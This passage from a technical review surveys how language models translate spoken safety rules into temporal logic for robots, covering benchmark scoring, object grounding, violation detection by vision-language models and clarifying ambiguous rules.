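| Qwen2.5-14B | grammar in prompt, blocking | 68 | 35 |
| Phi-3 Mini | blocking, examples, parser errors | 64 | 45 |
| Phi-3 Mini | the same, with grammar in prompt | 65 | 25 |
| Mistral-7B | all four | 65 | 27 |

In both comparisons, the extra help produced one more valid formula but at least 13 fewer correct ones. An engineer who monitored only the share of valid formulas would therefore have picked the worse setup for both Qwen and Phi-3. The examples helped most in getting the meaning right. For Mistral-7B, adding them to the first two aids raised the number of correct formulas from 4 to 27.

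LTLGuard then checks the requirements for contradictions. A solver searches for a trace that satisfies all the formulas and, if there is none, reports which ones conflict. Andresel and colleagues gave it three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. It correctly found the contradiction. When they reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model mistranslated it as "there are never any requests". The solver again reported a contradiction, this time between that formula and the third requirement, which exposed the mistranslation.

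The solver could catch the mistake only because the third requirement happened to conflict with it. In the dock example, the reversed formula is consistent with "Never come within a metre of the edge", because a robot that circles the middle of the dock forever satisfies both. The solver would report a conflict only if another rule made the robot stop while nobody was there.

### Checking against base safety rules

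A stricter test compares a new formula with base rules that an engineer has already approved. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) describes AutoSafeLTL, a system that accepts a formula only if every trace that satisfies it also satisfies the base rule. Otherwise, the system finds a trace that satisfies the formula but violates the rule. One language model then explains the problem, another rewrites the formula, and the check runs again.

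In a test on 50 driving instructions, 49 of the 50 formulas violated the base rule before repair. After up to 25 rounds of repair, the system had produced approved formulas for 36 instructions, and none of these violated the rule. It produced no approved formula for the other 14, partly because the checking software crashed and partly because no safe formula could fulfil some of the instructions. Returning nothing is reasonable in the second case.

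Li and colleagues report that 88% of the outputs kept the meaning of the original instruction. Some changes were deliberate, because the formula for an unsafe instruction has to change to become safe. But a repair can remove part of a harmless task. In their worked example, the driver should first "go straight for 200 meters". The repaired formula requires that, from the starting point, the car either does this at some time or never does. Every possible trip satisfies this, so that part of the formula no longer requires anything.

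The base rules are also translated from English, and Li and colleagues assume that somebody has already written them correctly. The rule in the example contains "right_turn → straight_500m → left_turn", which they explain as turning right, then going straight, then turning left. But in temporal logic the arrow means "if … then" at a single moment, and expressing a sequence requires "eventually" or "next". If a base rule has the wrong meaning, the check makes every new formula comply with the mistake.

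### Why lifted scores are too high

By 2025, published systems routinely scored above 90%. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) argue that these scores mostly measure the translation of lifted sentences. Their benchmark, VLTL-Bench, scores each step separately. Its settings are a warehouse, traffic lights, and search and rescue. A program generated the sentences from 43 templates. Each sentence comes with its lifted version, its formula, one trace the formula should accept, and one it should reject.

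When the testers supplied correctly lifted sentences, NL2TL translated 100% of them in all three settings. The same group then asked three GPT models to match each phrase to a condition in the system's vocabulary. The table gives the best result in each setting:

| Setting | Lifted translation (NL2TL) | Phrases grounded correctly | Sentences with every phrase correct | End to end (NL2TL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
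| Search and rescue | 100% | 82.3% | 68.6% | 54.4% |
| Traffic lights | 100% | 69.5% | 51.4% | 60.1% |
| Warehouse | 100% | 34.4% | 13.0% | 46.2% |

The warehouse is hardest because its sentences often describe objects without using the system's names for them. A bench is "the long chair", and a wine glass is "the glass for alcoholic beverage". A lifted score doesn't measure whether the program grounds these phrases correctly, so a formula counts as correct even if the program later links prop_1 to the wrong object. More phrases in a sentence also make an error more likely. If a program grounds each phrase correctly 70% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three phrases in a sentence right only 34% of the time.

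The end-to-end column probably still overstates the translator's accuracy. In the warehouse, at most 13% of sentences had every phrase right, yet 46.2% of the final formulas count as correct. These figures probably come from the two sample traces and not from a comparison of formulas. Across three systems and three settings, eight of the nine end-to-end figures are identical to those from the separate trace test, and the ninth differs by less than a point. A wrong formula can pass such a test. For example, suppose the rule is that at every moment the robot must deliver the bench, wait or look for the wine glass. If the robot waits throughout the first trace and does none of the three in the second, a formula that names the wrong furniture and the wrong glass gets both traces right.

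Grounding in a known vocabulary has since improved a lot. In *GinSign*, English and colleagues have a small model choose from a list of available actions, then from only the objects that fit the chosen action. Between 93.4% and 98.3% of complete formulas were equivalent to the reference. For actions absent from its training data, the model chose correctly in 83% to 93% of cases. GinSign doesn't handle numbers or time limits, so it can't translate the dock rule, which specifies two seconds.

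### Six models and 15 real requirements

Benchmarks built from templates contain few sentences that an engineer would write. Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from real specification documents and gave each to six language models, five times in separate sessions. The prompt contained two worked examples, and the models had to define the placeholders themselves. The researchers judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand and accepted those that differed from their own if the meaning fitted the requirement.

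| Model | Correct on a single attempt | At least one correct in five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

Newcomb and Ochoa note that the first column matters more in practice, because picking the one correct formula out of five requires knowing temporal logic. With only 15 requirements, each counts for almost seven percentage points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

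The failures clustered. Requirement 6 came out right in only five of 30 attempts, and four of the six models never got it right. It allows a manual override except during two military conditions called EMCON and HERO. A typical formula, from GPT 5-mini, was:

always (if automatic mode is on and neither EMCON nor HERO holds, then at the next step the override is permitted)

During EMCON, the "if" part is false, so the formula is satisfied whether or not the override is permitted. It forbids nothing in the two situations the exception was written for. The requirement needs the reverse conditional, which says that if the override is permitted, then neither condition holds. The same mistake on the dock would turn "The robot may enter the strip except when forklifts are turning" into "If no forklifts are turning, the robot may enter the strip," which a robot could satisfy while driving among turning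 forklifts.

Under Requirement 8, only the user who started a call can talk and "other users can only listen". The models translated it correctly in eight of 30 attempts. They usually translated either the part about the person talking or the part about the people listening, and omitted the other. Omissions were the most common type of error overall, with 32 cases, followed by badly defined placeholders, with 29.

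Length and apparent difficulty poorly predicted which requirements would be mistranslated. Newcomb and Ochoa had rated requirement 10 as hard, but all 30 attempts to translate it were correct. The requirement describes a failed call setup and a retry that continues until one of several things happens, and each part corresponds directly to an operator. Rules about who may do what are harder to translate, even when they are short, because they often leave the prohibition implicit.

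### Newer models and longer texts

Later models do very well on short, clear sentences. Saha and colleagues prompted Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 with five examples each and, after removing ambiguous sentences, measured average scores of 93.4% and 97.4% on two benchmarks. Their system, NeuroSTAR, which compares formulas from several runs and has a language model judge the traces on which they disagree, scored 96.4% and 100%. These results don't show whether the newer models would get requirement 6 right, because the benchmark sentences are easier. In one benchmark, they average nine words.

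Saha and colleagues also tried translating Virginia's driving laws, whose sections average 273 words. The four runs gave equivalent formulas for 86.7% of sentences on the nine-word benchmark, but for 25% on the laws. No reference formulas exist for these sections, so reviewers checked one trace that each final formula rejected, and judged that the trace broke the law in 89 of 106 cases.

This check catches formulas that forbid something legal but can't catch those that forbid too little, which is the more dangerous error for a safety rule. The reviewers never looked at traces the formulas accept, so a section could still have passed if NeuroSTAR had translated half of it and dropped the rest, as the six models did with requirement 8.

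### One reference formula per sentence

Most benchmarks store one reference formula for each sentence and count an answer as correct only if it is logically equivalent to that formula. This works for clear sentences, but when a sentence is ambiguous, the reference formula captures only one reading, and a translation based on another legitimate reading is marked wrong.

One benchmark contains the instruction "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there," where AP1 and AP2 are places. The reference formula allows the robot to visit AP2 before AP1, as long as it later goes to AP1 and then to AP2 for good. Saha and colleagues argue that the writer must have included "first" for a reason, so an early visit to AP2 should violate the instruction. Both readings are defensible. In the two benchmarks with this problem, they found 60 pairs, 31% of the total, where the two readings lead to different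 formulas.

Removing those pairs raised the average score of the two prompted models on one benchmark from 76.5% to 97.4%, because most of their apparent errors there had been on sentences with a second reading. AdaRule, a system that derives translation guidelines from a benchmark's training examples, had the best score with the ambiguous sentences included, 78.9%, but without them it scored 81.6%, well below the prompted models. It had presumably learned which reading the benchmark treats as correct, which is of little use when the person giving the rule means the other one.

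Andresel and colleagues measured the same effect on 36 difficult sentences from nl2spec, a system that lets users correct parts of a translation. LTLGuard matched the reference formula for 18 of them (50%), and the count rose to 23 (63.9%) when the researchers also accepted other plausible readings. The researchers couldn't work out what one of the sentences, "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover", meant even with the reference formula.

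Accepting several readings makes the scoring fairer to the translator, but it makes the score less useful for judging whether a translated rule is safe to use. In the earlier test on 70 requirements, one mismatch came from "The system shall eventually reach a safe state." LTLGuard's formula requires the system to reach a safe state at least once, while the expected formula requires it to keep returning to one. A chemical plant that reaches a safe state once and then leaves it for good satisfies only LTLGuard's formula. An evaluator can reasonably accept both formulas, but the benchmark has no plant operator who could say which one was meant.

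A match with the reference has the same limitation. Suppose a foreman says "Whenever the lights and the alarm do not work, park" and means that both have failed. The benchmark's preferred reading is wrong for that foreman but would still get full marks. A program that asked "Both, or either one?" would get no credit under this scoring, because a question isn't equivalent to any formula.

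## Finding the objects and places a rule refers to

Even if the foreman, the engineer and the translator all agree on "always (distance from the robot to the edge > 1 m)", the robot still has to find the edge. An engineer could draw the edge of a dock on a map once, but spills, ladders and taped-off areas come and go, so a program has to find them in camera images. The safety filter then measures distances from whatever that program marks, so a marking error can put the robot in danger even when the formula is correct. If the marked edge lies 0.4 m beyond the real drop, a robot that keeps a metre from the mark may be only 0.6 m from the drop. If the program finds no edge, the avoid set is empty and the filter lets the robot drive off the dock.

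### Learning to mark forbidden squares

In one early approach, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) trained a neural network to turn a sentence directly into a map of forbidden squares, without using a formula. An agent collects balls, boxes and keys in a simulated world of 13 by 13 squares, some containing lava, water or grass, while obeying one rule in English. Online workers wrote 984 rules for this world in their own words, such as "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them." Other rules limit how often the agent may step on lava, or forbid water only after the agent has walked on grass.

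The network outputs a mask and the number of times the agent may break the ban. The mask is a grid of zeros and ones covering the 7 by 7 block of squares around the agent, with a one wherever the network locates the forbidden thing. For rules about order, the network also stores where the agent has been, so that the water squares can switch from zero to one after the agent walks on grass. This record does the same job as the clock in the forklift example.

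To train the network, Yang and colleagues let the agent move at random and used the simulator's records to work out the correct mask for each view. A second network learned to collect objects while respecting the masks. On rules with unfamiliar wording, this two-part agent committed up to 1.8 times fewer violations than a single network that received the text and the view together. It still broke rules, and the training method is designed only to keep the average number of violations low.

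The dock is harder than this world in two ways. The agent received its surroundings as a grid of labelled squares and had to recognise only three hazards, whereas a camera image of a loading bay has no such labels. Training also required a correct mask for every example. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) removes the need for these masks by using language models to detect when the agent has broken a rule, so its reliability depends on how accurately they detect violations.

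### From a phrase to a patch of floor

Santos and colleagues built their system for rooms with real furniture. It processes a rule in five steps:

1. A person says, for example, "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape."
2. OWLv2, a model that finds objects in images from a free description, draws a rectangle around whatever matches the phrase.
3. The camera also measures depth, so the program can project the rectangle onto the floor.
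4. The program adds this patch of floor to the avoid set, which already contains the walls and furniture.
5. It updates the backward reachable tube, starting from the old one to save time, since most of the room is unchanged.

Without the rule, the robot would have no reason to avoid some of these places. Ordinary mapping software registers shapes, and a rug or gym mat is flat enough to look like free floor.

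Santos and colleagues tested how much wording matters by comparing the final patch with the true area in a simulator. In a living room with a workout corner, the phrase "floormat and weights" produced a patch 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size, which covered most of the room. In a hallway, four names for the same rug, from "carpet" to "rug in the hallway", all produced patches close to the true size.

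A ratio of 0.83 means that at least 17% of the workout area stayed open to the robot. Even a patch with a ratio of 1, exactly the size of the rug, leaves half the rug unprotected if it lies half a rug's width to one side. A stricter score divides the area that the patch and the rug share by the area that at least one of them covers, which gives one third in this example.

This score was fairly low in both rooms. Santos and colleagues explain that their program ignores pixels beyond a certain distance, so the far parts of an area stay unmarked. They found that this hardly affected the robot's driving, which is plausible as long as the cut-off is longer than the distance at which the filter has to take over. On the dock, the takeover distance was 3 m for a robot moving at 2 m/s with a threshold of 1 m.

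The 4.04 has more than one possible cause. The simulator's "true" area was the mat and the weights, but someone who says "exercise station" might also mean the space around them where people swing barbells. Few speakers would mean most of the living room, though. Rectangles also add area. In a picture taken from directly overhead, a yellow line 4 m long and 0.1 m wide that ran diagonally would cover 0.4 m², while the rectangle around it would cover 8.4 m², 21 times as much. With caution tape, a generous rectangle can help, because the rule concerns the floor inside the tape, which a tight outline of the tape would leave unmarked.

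In both simulated rooms, the robot with the language-informed filter was the only one of four versions that obeyed the rule. Another version, which had no filter but whose planner knew about the marked area, crashed in the living room and drove over the rug in the hallway. On a real robot, going around the caution tape took 26.2 seconds, while a version that cut straight through took 17.6. These comparisons used one command per scene, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

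### Commands that come late

Santos and colleagues also gave the command "Avoid the floor mat and weights" 6, 9 or 12 seconds after the robot had set off. Updating the filter took 3 seconds. The filter kept the robot off the mat when the command came early enough for the update to finish. When the command came at 9 seconds, the planner without a filter slowed down but couldn't turn fast enough. At 12 seconds, the command came too late even for the filter, which could only steer the robot out of the forbidden area as fast as possible.

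During the update, the robot still follows the old avoid set. The simulated robot had a top speed of 1 m/s and could cover 3 m in that time. The dock robot, at 2 m/s, would cover 6 m and then need another 2 m to brake, so a warning about a spill 7 m ahead would come too late. An engineer could fix much of this by making the robot brake as soon as it receives a new rule and wait for the update before driving on. It would then stop after 2 m. The simulated robot could not do this because its minimum speed was 0.1 m/s.

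### Outlines instead of rectangles

Feng and colleagues, whose safety-rule template was described earlier, replaced the rectangle with an outline. They combined two vision programs. One recognises objects from a description but draws their borders roughly. The other draws accurate borders around objects without identifying which one the rule refers to. The system keeps the accurate shapes that overlap enough with the rough ones.

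To compare the two approaches, they ran the rectangle method of Santos and colleagues with their own safety filter. For four rules such as "avoid the swimming pool", with five runs each, the results were:

| Marking method | Runs that obeyed the rule | Runs that timed out because the marked area was too large |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 70% | 45% |
| Outlines | 100% | 5% |

The rectangles often marked so much floor that they blocked the only way to the goal, yet they still missed floor they should have marked, and the robot broke the rule in six of the 20 runs. Rectangles did better on rules such as "don't go beneath the table", which the robot obeyed in 96% of runs. A rectangle around a table, projected downwards, happens to cover the floor under it, even though the method has no representation of "beneath".

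These simulations gave the robot noise-free sensors and its exact position. Feng and colleagues expect missed objects and drift to produce wrong avoid sets on real robots. Drift is the slow build-up of error in a robot's position estimate. If the estimate is off by 0.3 m, a car that the robot detected a minute ago is 0.3 m from its place on the map, which is more than the 0.25 m clearance that one of their rules requires around cars.

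### General rules and the things on a map

Some rules name no specific object or place. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, start from general rules such as "do not physically harm anyone" and "stay away from hazardous areas". The first stage of their system, RoboGuard, interprets these rules for a particular building. The robot's map lists objects and regions and links the places it can travel between. GPT-4o receives this map, the rules and the robot's commands, such as "goto" and "inspect". It reasons through the rules one at a time and writes a linear temporal logic formula for each.

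In one example, the map contains a person, a drill and a doorway. GPT-4o wrote three formulas:

- always (not go to the person), because the robot might collide with them
- always (not inspect the drill), because a drill is potentially harmful
- always (if the robot goes to the doorway, then eventually not go to the doorway), because it should not block the way

When GPT-4o had to write the formulas without reasoning first, it forgot the person and banned the doorway completely.

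The better set also has problems. GPT-4o's explanation of the third formula requires the robot to leave the doorway "immediately", but the formula sets no deadline. The first formula rules out the person as a destination but doesn't limit how closely the robot may pass them on its way elsewhere. The ban on inspecting the drill is hard to justify from any of the general rules, and it would be a nuisance in a workshop.

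RoboGuard can only write formulas about things on the map. In a trial with a real robot, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no formula about people until the mapping software detected someone. Anyone the software misses or mislabels as an object gets no such protection. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore list an accurate and current map as a requirement. On the dock, if the software recorded boxes and people but not drops, RoboGuard could not apply "stay away from hazardous areas" to the edge.

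A rule can also depend on something a camera doesn't show. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), models had to point to objects in images while respecting limits such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg." Every model broke the limits at least 30% of the time. To follow the 20kg limit, a model has to recognise a box and guess what is inside it.

### One filter for many sentences

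Tabbara and colleagues' filter for a robot arm does not mark a region to avoid. Instead, a neural network scores the arm's next movement using camera images, the arm's position and a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle". If the score is too low, the filter substitutes a safer movement close to the planned one. A new sentence takes effect without a new reachability calculation. But because the avoid set exists only in the network's scores, nobody can check its location on a map.

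They tested the filter in simulation on 50 scenes per task. In one task the arm moved a block to a goal, and in the other it wiped dirt off a table. Each rule named one or two objects to avoid. The table gives the share of scenes in which the arm hit one of them:

| Task | No filter | Filter with camera images | Filter with exact object positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | 76% | 46% | 46% |
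| Wiping the table | 84% | 72% | 48% |

The last column separates vision errors from other errors. When the arm was moving a block, the filter did no better with exact positions than with images, so poor vision can't be the main reason for the remaining collisions. Some happen because the arm swerves away from one forbidden object and into another next to it. For wiping, using images instead of exact positions added 24 percentage points. Tabbara and colleagues found that the filter often failed when the arm overlapped an object in the picture, because an arm in front of a bottle can look the same as an arm touching it.

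The filter also interfered with the tasks. With camera images, the share of blocks that reached the goal fell from 100% to 40%, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6%.

A filter could reduce collisions simply by keeping the arm away from everything, so Tabbara and colleagues checked whether this one responds to the name in the rule. They placed two objects in each scene, named only one in the rule, and steered the arm towards each in separate runs:

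| Task | Arm hit the named object | Arm touched the unnamed object |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | 26% | 74% |
| Wiping the table | 38% | 56% |
| Moving a block, new objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping the table, new objects | 56% | 70% |

With familiar objects, the arm stayed clear of the named object in 74% of the block-moving runs and of the harmless one in 26%, so the name clearly makes a difference. For objects absent from the filter's training, such as a moka pot, the gap between the two rates shrinks from 48 points to 8.

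### A cube that isn't there

In another task, the arm stacked three coloured blocks in a fixed order, and the rule named the next block to pick up, as in "grasp the red cube". Tabbara and colleagues then replaced the two loose cubes with cylinders in new colours but kept the word "cube" in the rule. The arm still picked up the blocks in the right order in 64% of runs, compared with 72% when the rule correctly said "cylinder". When the loose blocks were a cube and a cylinder of the same colour, so that only shape distinguished them, the arm succeeded in 62% of runs. The filter evidently uses both colour and shape, and can rely on colour when the rule names the wrong shape.

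In the 64% figure, choosing the cylinder of the right colour counts as correct. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could also refuse to act, and that the better choice depends on what the user wants.

People often use the wrong noun, which is a good reason for a robot to choose the nearest match when no object fits the description exactly. If the only yellow thing on the table is a cylinder, a colleague asked for "the yellow cube" will pick it up without comment. People would soon stop using a robot that halted at every such mistake.

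However, an object may be missing because the speaker is thinking of another table, somebody has taken the cube away, or the vision program has overlooked it. The nearest match is then the wrong object, and the speaker may find out only after the robot has picked it up. It can also be unclear which match is nearest. In this test, the block at the bottom of the stack was still a cube, so one object had the right colour and another had the right shape.

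The case for refusing is weaker when the rule is a prohibition. Suppose the rule is "Avoid the wine bottle" and the program finds only a bottle that might contain vinegar. Treating it as the wine bottle usually adds a small detour, while dropping the rule leaves the bottle unprotected if it does contain wine. If there is no bottle, the avoid set is empty and the rule doesn't restrict the arm, but the program has to keep checking in case someone puts one on the table. In a room full of bottles, though, avoiding every near match might leave the arm no free path.

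### Can a model see that a rule has been broken?

To train their filter, Tabbara and colleagues needed to know which states were failures. The simulator supplied exact distances, but a real kitchen has no such record. They therefore tested whether vision-language models, which take images as well as text, could make this judgement. Eleven models saw 500 images together with a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle". Half of the images showed a violation, for example a gripper touching the bottle or a bottle that had already fallen over. Seven of the models did as follows:

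| Model | Violations detected | Safe images judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 9.2% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 performed best overall, answering 75.8% of the questions correctly. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected more violations, but it also flagged almost two thirds of the safe images. Five of the eleven models detected fewer than 10% of the violations. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on this test because a model that always answers "safe" would still get half of it right.

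False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than in the test. If only 1% of a robot's images showed a violation, about nine out of ten of Gemini's alarms would be false, even though it rarely flags a safe image. It would still miss 44% of the violations.

Many of the mistakes probably start with basic perception. Gemini correctly named the object in the gripper 74.2% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 46.0% of the time. For the object closest to the gripper, the figures were 73.0% and 52.2%. This weakness may already be shrinking, since the newer GPT-6 Astra did well on FlowBench, although that benchmark uses different images and questions. Showing the models ten images in a row instead of one didn't help, and Gemini then detected only 37.6% of the sequences with a violation.

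In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test without specific rules. The models had to judge whether a simulated household robot had dropped or bumped into something. On 249 recordings of a robot acting on its own, GPT-5-mini was right 72.7% of the time, while always answering "safe" would have scored 66.7%. Qwen3-VL-8B again detected no unsafe recordings, but it reached 74.7% after training on examples from the same project. Even these scores overstate how well the models would do on a working robot, because the images from each unsafe recording were centred on the moment when things went wrong, which can't be identified in advance in real use.

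A correct judgement also has to come early enough for the robot to avoid the danger. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) had three models classify 34,912 moments from recordings of mobile robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Qwen was the most accurate overall, but InternVL was better at warning early in several set-ups. If the dock robot is moving at 2 m/s, a model that recognises the danger only 1 m from the drop does so too late to help.

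*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) tested how well eight models detect violations of written safety rules in images, including images of food preparation and building sites. Gemini models also did best here, detecting the largest share of violations in all four subject areas.

These tests used models older than the current flagships, so a designer could probably do better today. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents a successor to the best model in the 500-image test and reports significant gains in following safety instructions. The new model also looks for spills and slips in live video instead of single images. Running it on the same 500 images would show how many more violations it detects when the rule names a particular bottle.

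## Detecting an unclear rule and asking about it

Only the foreman can say which edge the rule was about, and asking takes a few seconds. Deciding when to ask is harder, because a robot would be a nuisance if it asked about every rule but would sometimes enforce the wrong rule if it never asked.

### Two kinds of doubt

A translation can be uncertain because the sentence is unclear or because the system may have written the wrong formula. The foreman can resolve the first kind of uncertainty by answering a question. But if the sentence was clear and the system put a bracket in the wrong place, asking what the sentence means won't help. That kind of error calls for a better translator or a check of the formula.

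Many systems measure doubt by translating a sentence several times and counting how often the results agree. A language model picks each symbol partly at random, so its output varies when several symbols have similar scores. Agreement therefore measures how stable the model's translation is, rather than whether the sentence is ambiguous. Suppose the foreman says, "Stay out of the bay unless the inspector has cleared it," and means that one clearance ends the ban. A model trained mostly on examples with standing conditions might return "always (not in the bay, or a clearance is in force)" 20 times out of 20. The results agree completely, but the sentence still has two readings. Conversely, a clear but complicated sentence can produce five different formulas, four of them wrong.

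*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to translate English sentences into STL five times each. The translation was wrong in 77.8% of cases when the five formulas differed in meaning, so a difference is a useful warning, but it was still wrong in 37.5% of cases when all five had the same meaning. "Wrong" means the formula differed from the benchmark's reference formula, so these figures can include ambiguous sentences where the model's formula matched the other reading.

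### Editable pieces and majority votes

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that shows users how it divided up their sentence. Along with the formula, the tool lists partial translations, each pairing a phrase with a piece of the formula, such as "do not hold at the same time" with "not (g0 and g1)". The user can add, change or delete pairs, and the model then translates the sentence again with the corrected pairs in its prompt. The tool also shows a confidence score, based on how many of several runs produced the same result.

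The score has the weakness just described, but the list gives a person a chance to spot a wrong reading. One expert wrote "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps" and meant that b must hold now or one step later. The tool's formula required b exactly two steps later. Replacing the piece for the second half of the sentence fixed the whole formula. (A third reading, in which b must hold at both of the next two steps, is at least as natural.)

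Five experts supplied 36 deliberately difficult sentences, at least nine of them ambiguous. The tool translated 16 correctly at first and 31 after up to three rounds of editing. Edits can therefore repair a translation, but Cosler and colleagues made them knowing which formula each expert wanted, so the test doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would notice that a translation needs repair.

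Some ambiguities aren't worth a question. Cosler and colleagues say that a person has to settle the grouping in "a holds until b holds or always a holds", which could be either of these:

- (a until b) or (always a)
- a until (b or always a)

Both formulas accept the same traces, because if a holds up to some moment and always from then on, it holds at every moment. A program can avoid pointless questions by testing whether two formulas are logically equivalent before asking the user to choose between them.

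*SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, describes a system that plans tasks for drones and robot arms. One language model explains and rewords the user's command in 20 ways, and a second model translates each version into a formula ten times. The system then uses an equivalence test to group the 200 formulas by meaning and keeps the largest group. This voting raised accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% on drone commands and by four to eight percentage points on three other test sets.

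A majority vote over enough independent attempts makes a model that is right more than half the time very reliable. With 201 attempts that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99% of cases. But the vote amplifies a mere preference in the same way. If a model reads an ambiguous sentence one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time, the vote will nearly always return the first reading, and the user won't hear about the second.

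Wu and colleagues illustrate the vote with the command "Once you've visited A, the following step requires you to visit B." Most of the formulas shown require the robot to go to B in the step after any visit to A, but one requires it to visit A and, at some later point, B. A robot that never visits A satisfies the first reading but violates the second. The vote produced the better reading here, but it would have returned the same formula with a 110–90 vote as with a unanimous one. A system that also reported the size of the second group could ask the user when the vote is close.

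### How Amazon reports an ambiguous sentence

Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon's Bedrock AI service, translate text into logic and test its claims against a set of policy rules. According to AWS's *TranslationAmbiguous*, when a text has "multiple valid logical interpretations", the service returns a special result and needs clarification before it can continue.

According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslationAmbiguousFinding*, an ambiguous-translation result can contain the competing interpretations and up to two scenarios that show how they differ. For the rule "Stay out of the bay unless the light is green", a good scenario would be one where the light is green from 10 s to 20 s and a robot drives in at 30 s. The foreman can say, without reading a formula, whether that is allowed.

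Each translation also carries a confidence score between 0 and 1, which AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslation* describes as the system's certainty about the translation. The format therefore records ambiguity in a sentence separately from uncertainty about its translation. An ambiguous sentence can have two readings that are both translated with high confidence, and a clear sentence can have a single translation with a low score.

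The service can also report that claims are valid, which AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding* defines as true "with no possible alternative interpretations". This is a strong claim about text translated from English, because a program can compare only the readings it has found. If the translation step misses a reading, that reading can't prevent a verdict of valid.

### Asking before translating

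An alternative is to check the English itself for ambiguity. Abugurain and Park (2024), in *Integrating Disambiguation and User Preferences into Large Language Models*, built an early system that does this for robot navigation. A classifier flags ambiguous commands, GPT-4 asks the user a question, and the program uses the answer to rewrite the command. They distinguish ambiguity from missing preferences. "Go to the room I like the most" is unambiguous in their sense because exactly one room fits, but the robot has to ask which room that is and can remember the answer.

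After the rewriting, the classifier's ambiguity estimates for the commands fell by 36.8% on average. This drop doesn't show that the commands now matched what the user meant. In one example, the user explains that "the illuminated space" is the red room. The rewritten command tells the robot to bypass the red room and then go through the blue room to reach the red room.

ClarifySTL, the system from Fang and colleagues, has separate procedures for missing information and for ambiguity. It works as follows:

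1. A detector labels the requirement as complete or as lacking a time, a number or a logical condition. The detector is a small language model that learned from requirements GPT-4o had deliberately damaged, for instance by changing "speed exceeds 50" to "speed is high".
2. If something is missing, GPT-4o asks about that part only. The user can answer or reply that nothing is missing.
3. GPT-4o adds the answer to the requirement, and the detector checks the new version. These steps repeat until the detector finds no gap.
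4. A second detector looks for ambiguity. It turns the requirement into a list of numbers and passes them to a small network trained to group ambiguous requirements together, away from clear ones.
5. If the requirement is ambiguous, GPT-4o writes several candidate formulas and turns each back into English. It then compares the English versions with the original and asks about a point on which they differ.
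6. GPT-4o adds this answer too, and the second detector checks again until it finds no ambiguity.
7. Another model translates the final text into STL.

Turning a formula back into English is called back-translation. With back-translation in step 5, 94.6% of GPT-4o's questions addressed the real ambiguity. Only 67.1% did when GPT-4o compared the formulas directly.

Step 5 still relies on repeated sampling. If all the candidates share one reading, there is no difference to ask about, and if some are mistranslations, the question may concern the model's own error. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework treats some of GPT-4o's translation errors as ambiguities. This seems to be rare for clear sentences, since GPT-4o generated no questions about 50 unambiguous requirements, although two of its outputs were unusable. The separate detector in step 4 is the stronger part of the design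 because it can flag a sentence that the model translates the same way every time.

Fang and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 90.9% for the two types of gap. For ambiguity alone, the detector was correct roughly 91% to 93% of the time on three test sets. Computer science students with some training in STL scored 72% to 73%. General models such as GPT-4o, asked directly whether a requirement was ambiguous, scored between 43% and 59%, which is close to guessing, though newer general models may do better. The detector may be less accurate on rules for a loading dock, because its training and test sentences come from the same two collections, which consist largely of computer-generated requirements about named signals.

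Ten people tested the whole process by answering the system's questions, and it clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements. All ten had at least three years of experience with STL, so they probably understood questions about time intervals better than a foreman would. The process took 3.7 rounds per requirement on one collection. At that rate, 30 unclear rules would take about 110 rounds, and most foremen would give up well before the end.

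### A correct formula for the worked example

These steps turned the requirement about signals x1 and x2 into:

F[10,150](x1 > 0.2) → G[0,30](x2 < 0.5)

The 30 seconds start at time zero instead of when x1 first exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, and "decrease 0.5" has become "below 0.5".

A correct formula has to pick out the first reading of x1 above 0.2 and compare x2 with its own earlier value. An STL predicate looks at one moment only, so the comparison needs an extra signal, much as the forklift rule needed a clock:

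drop(t) = x2(t − 30) − x2(t)

This is the amount by which x2 has fallen over the last 30 seconds. The following condition must then hold at 10 s:

(always, for 140 s, x1 ≤ 0.2) or ((x1 ≤ 0.2) until, within 140 s, (x1 > 0.2 and, 30 s later, drop ≥ 0.5))

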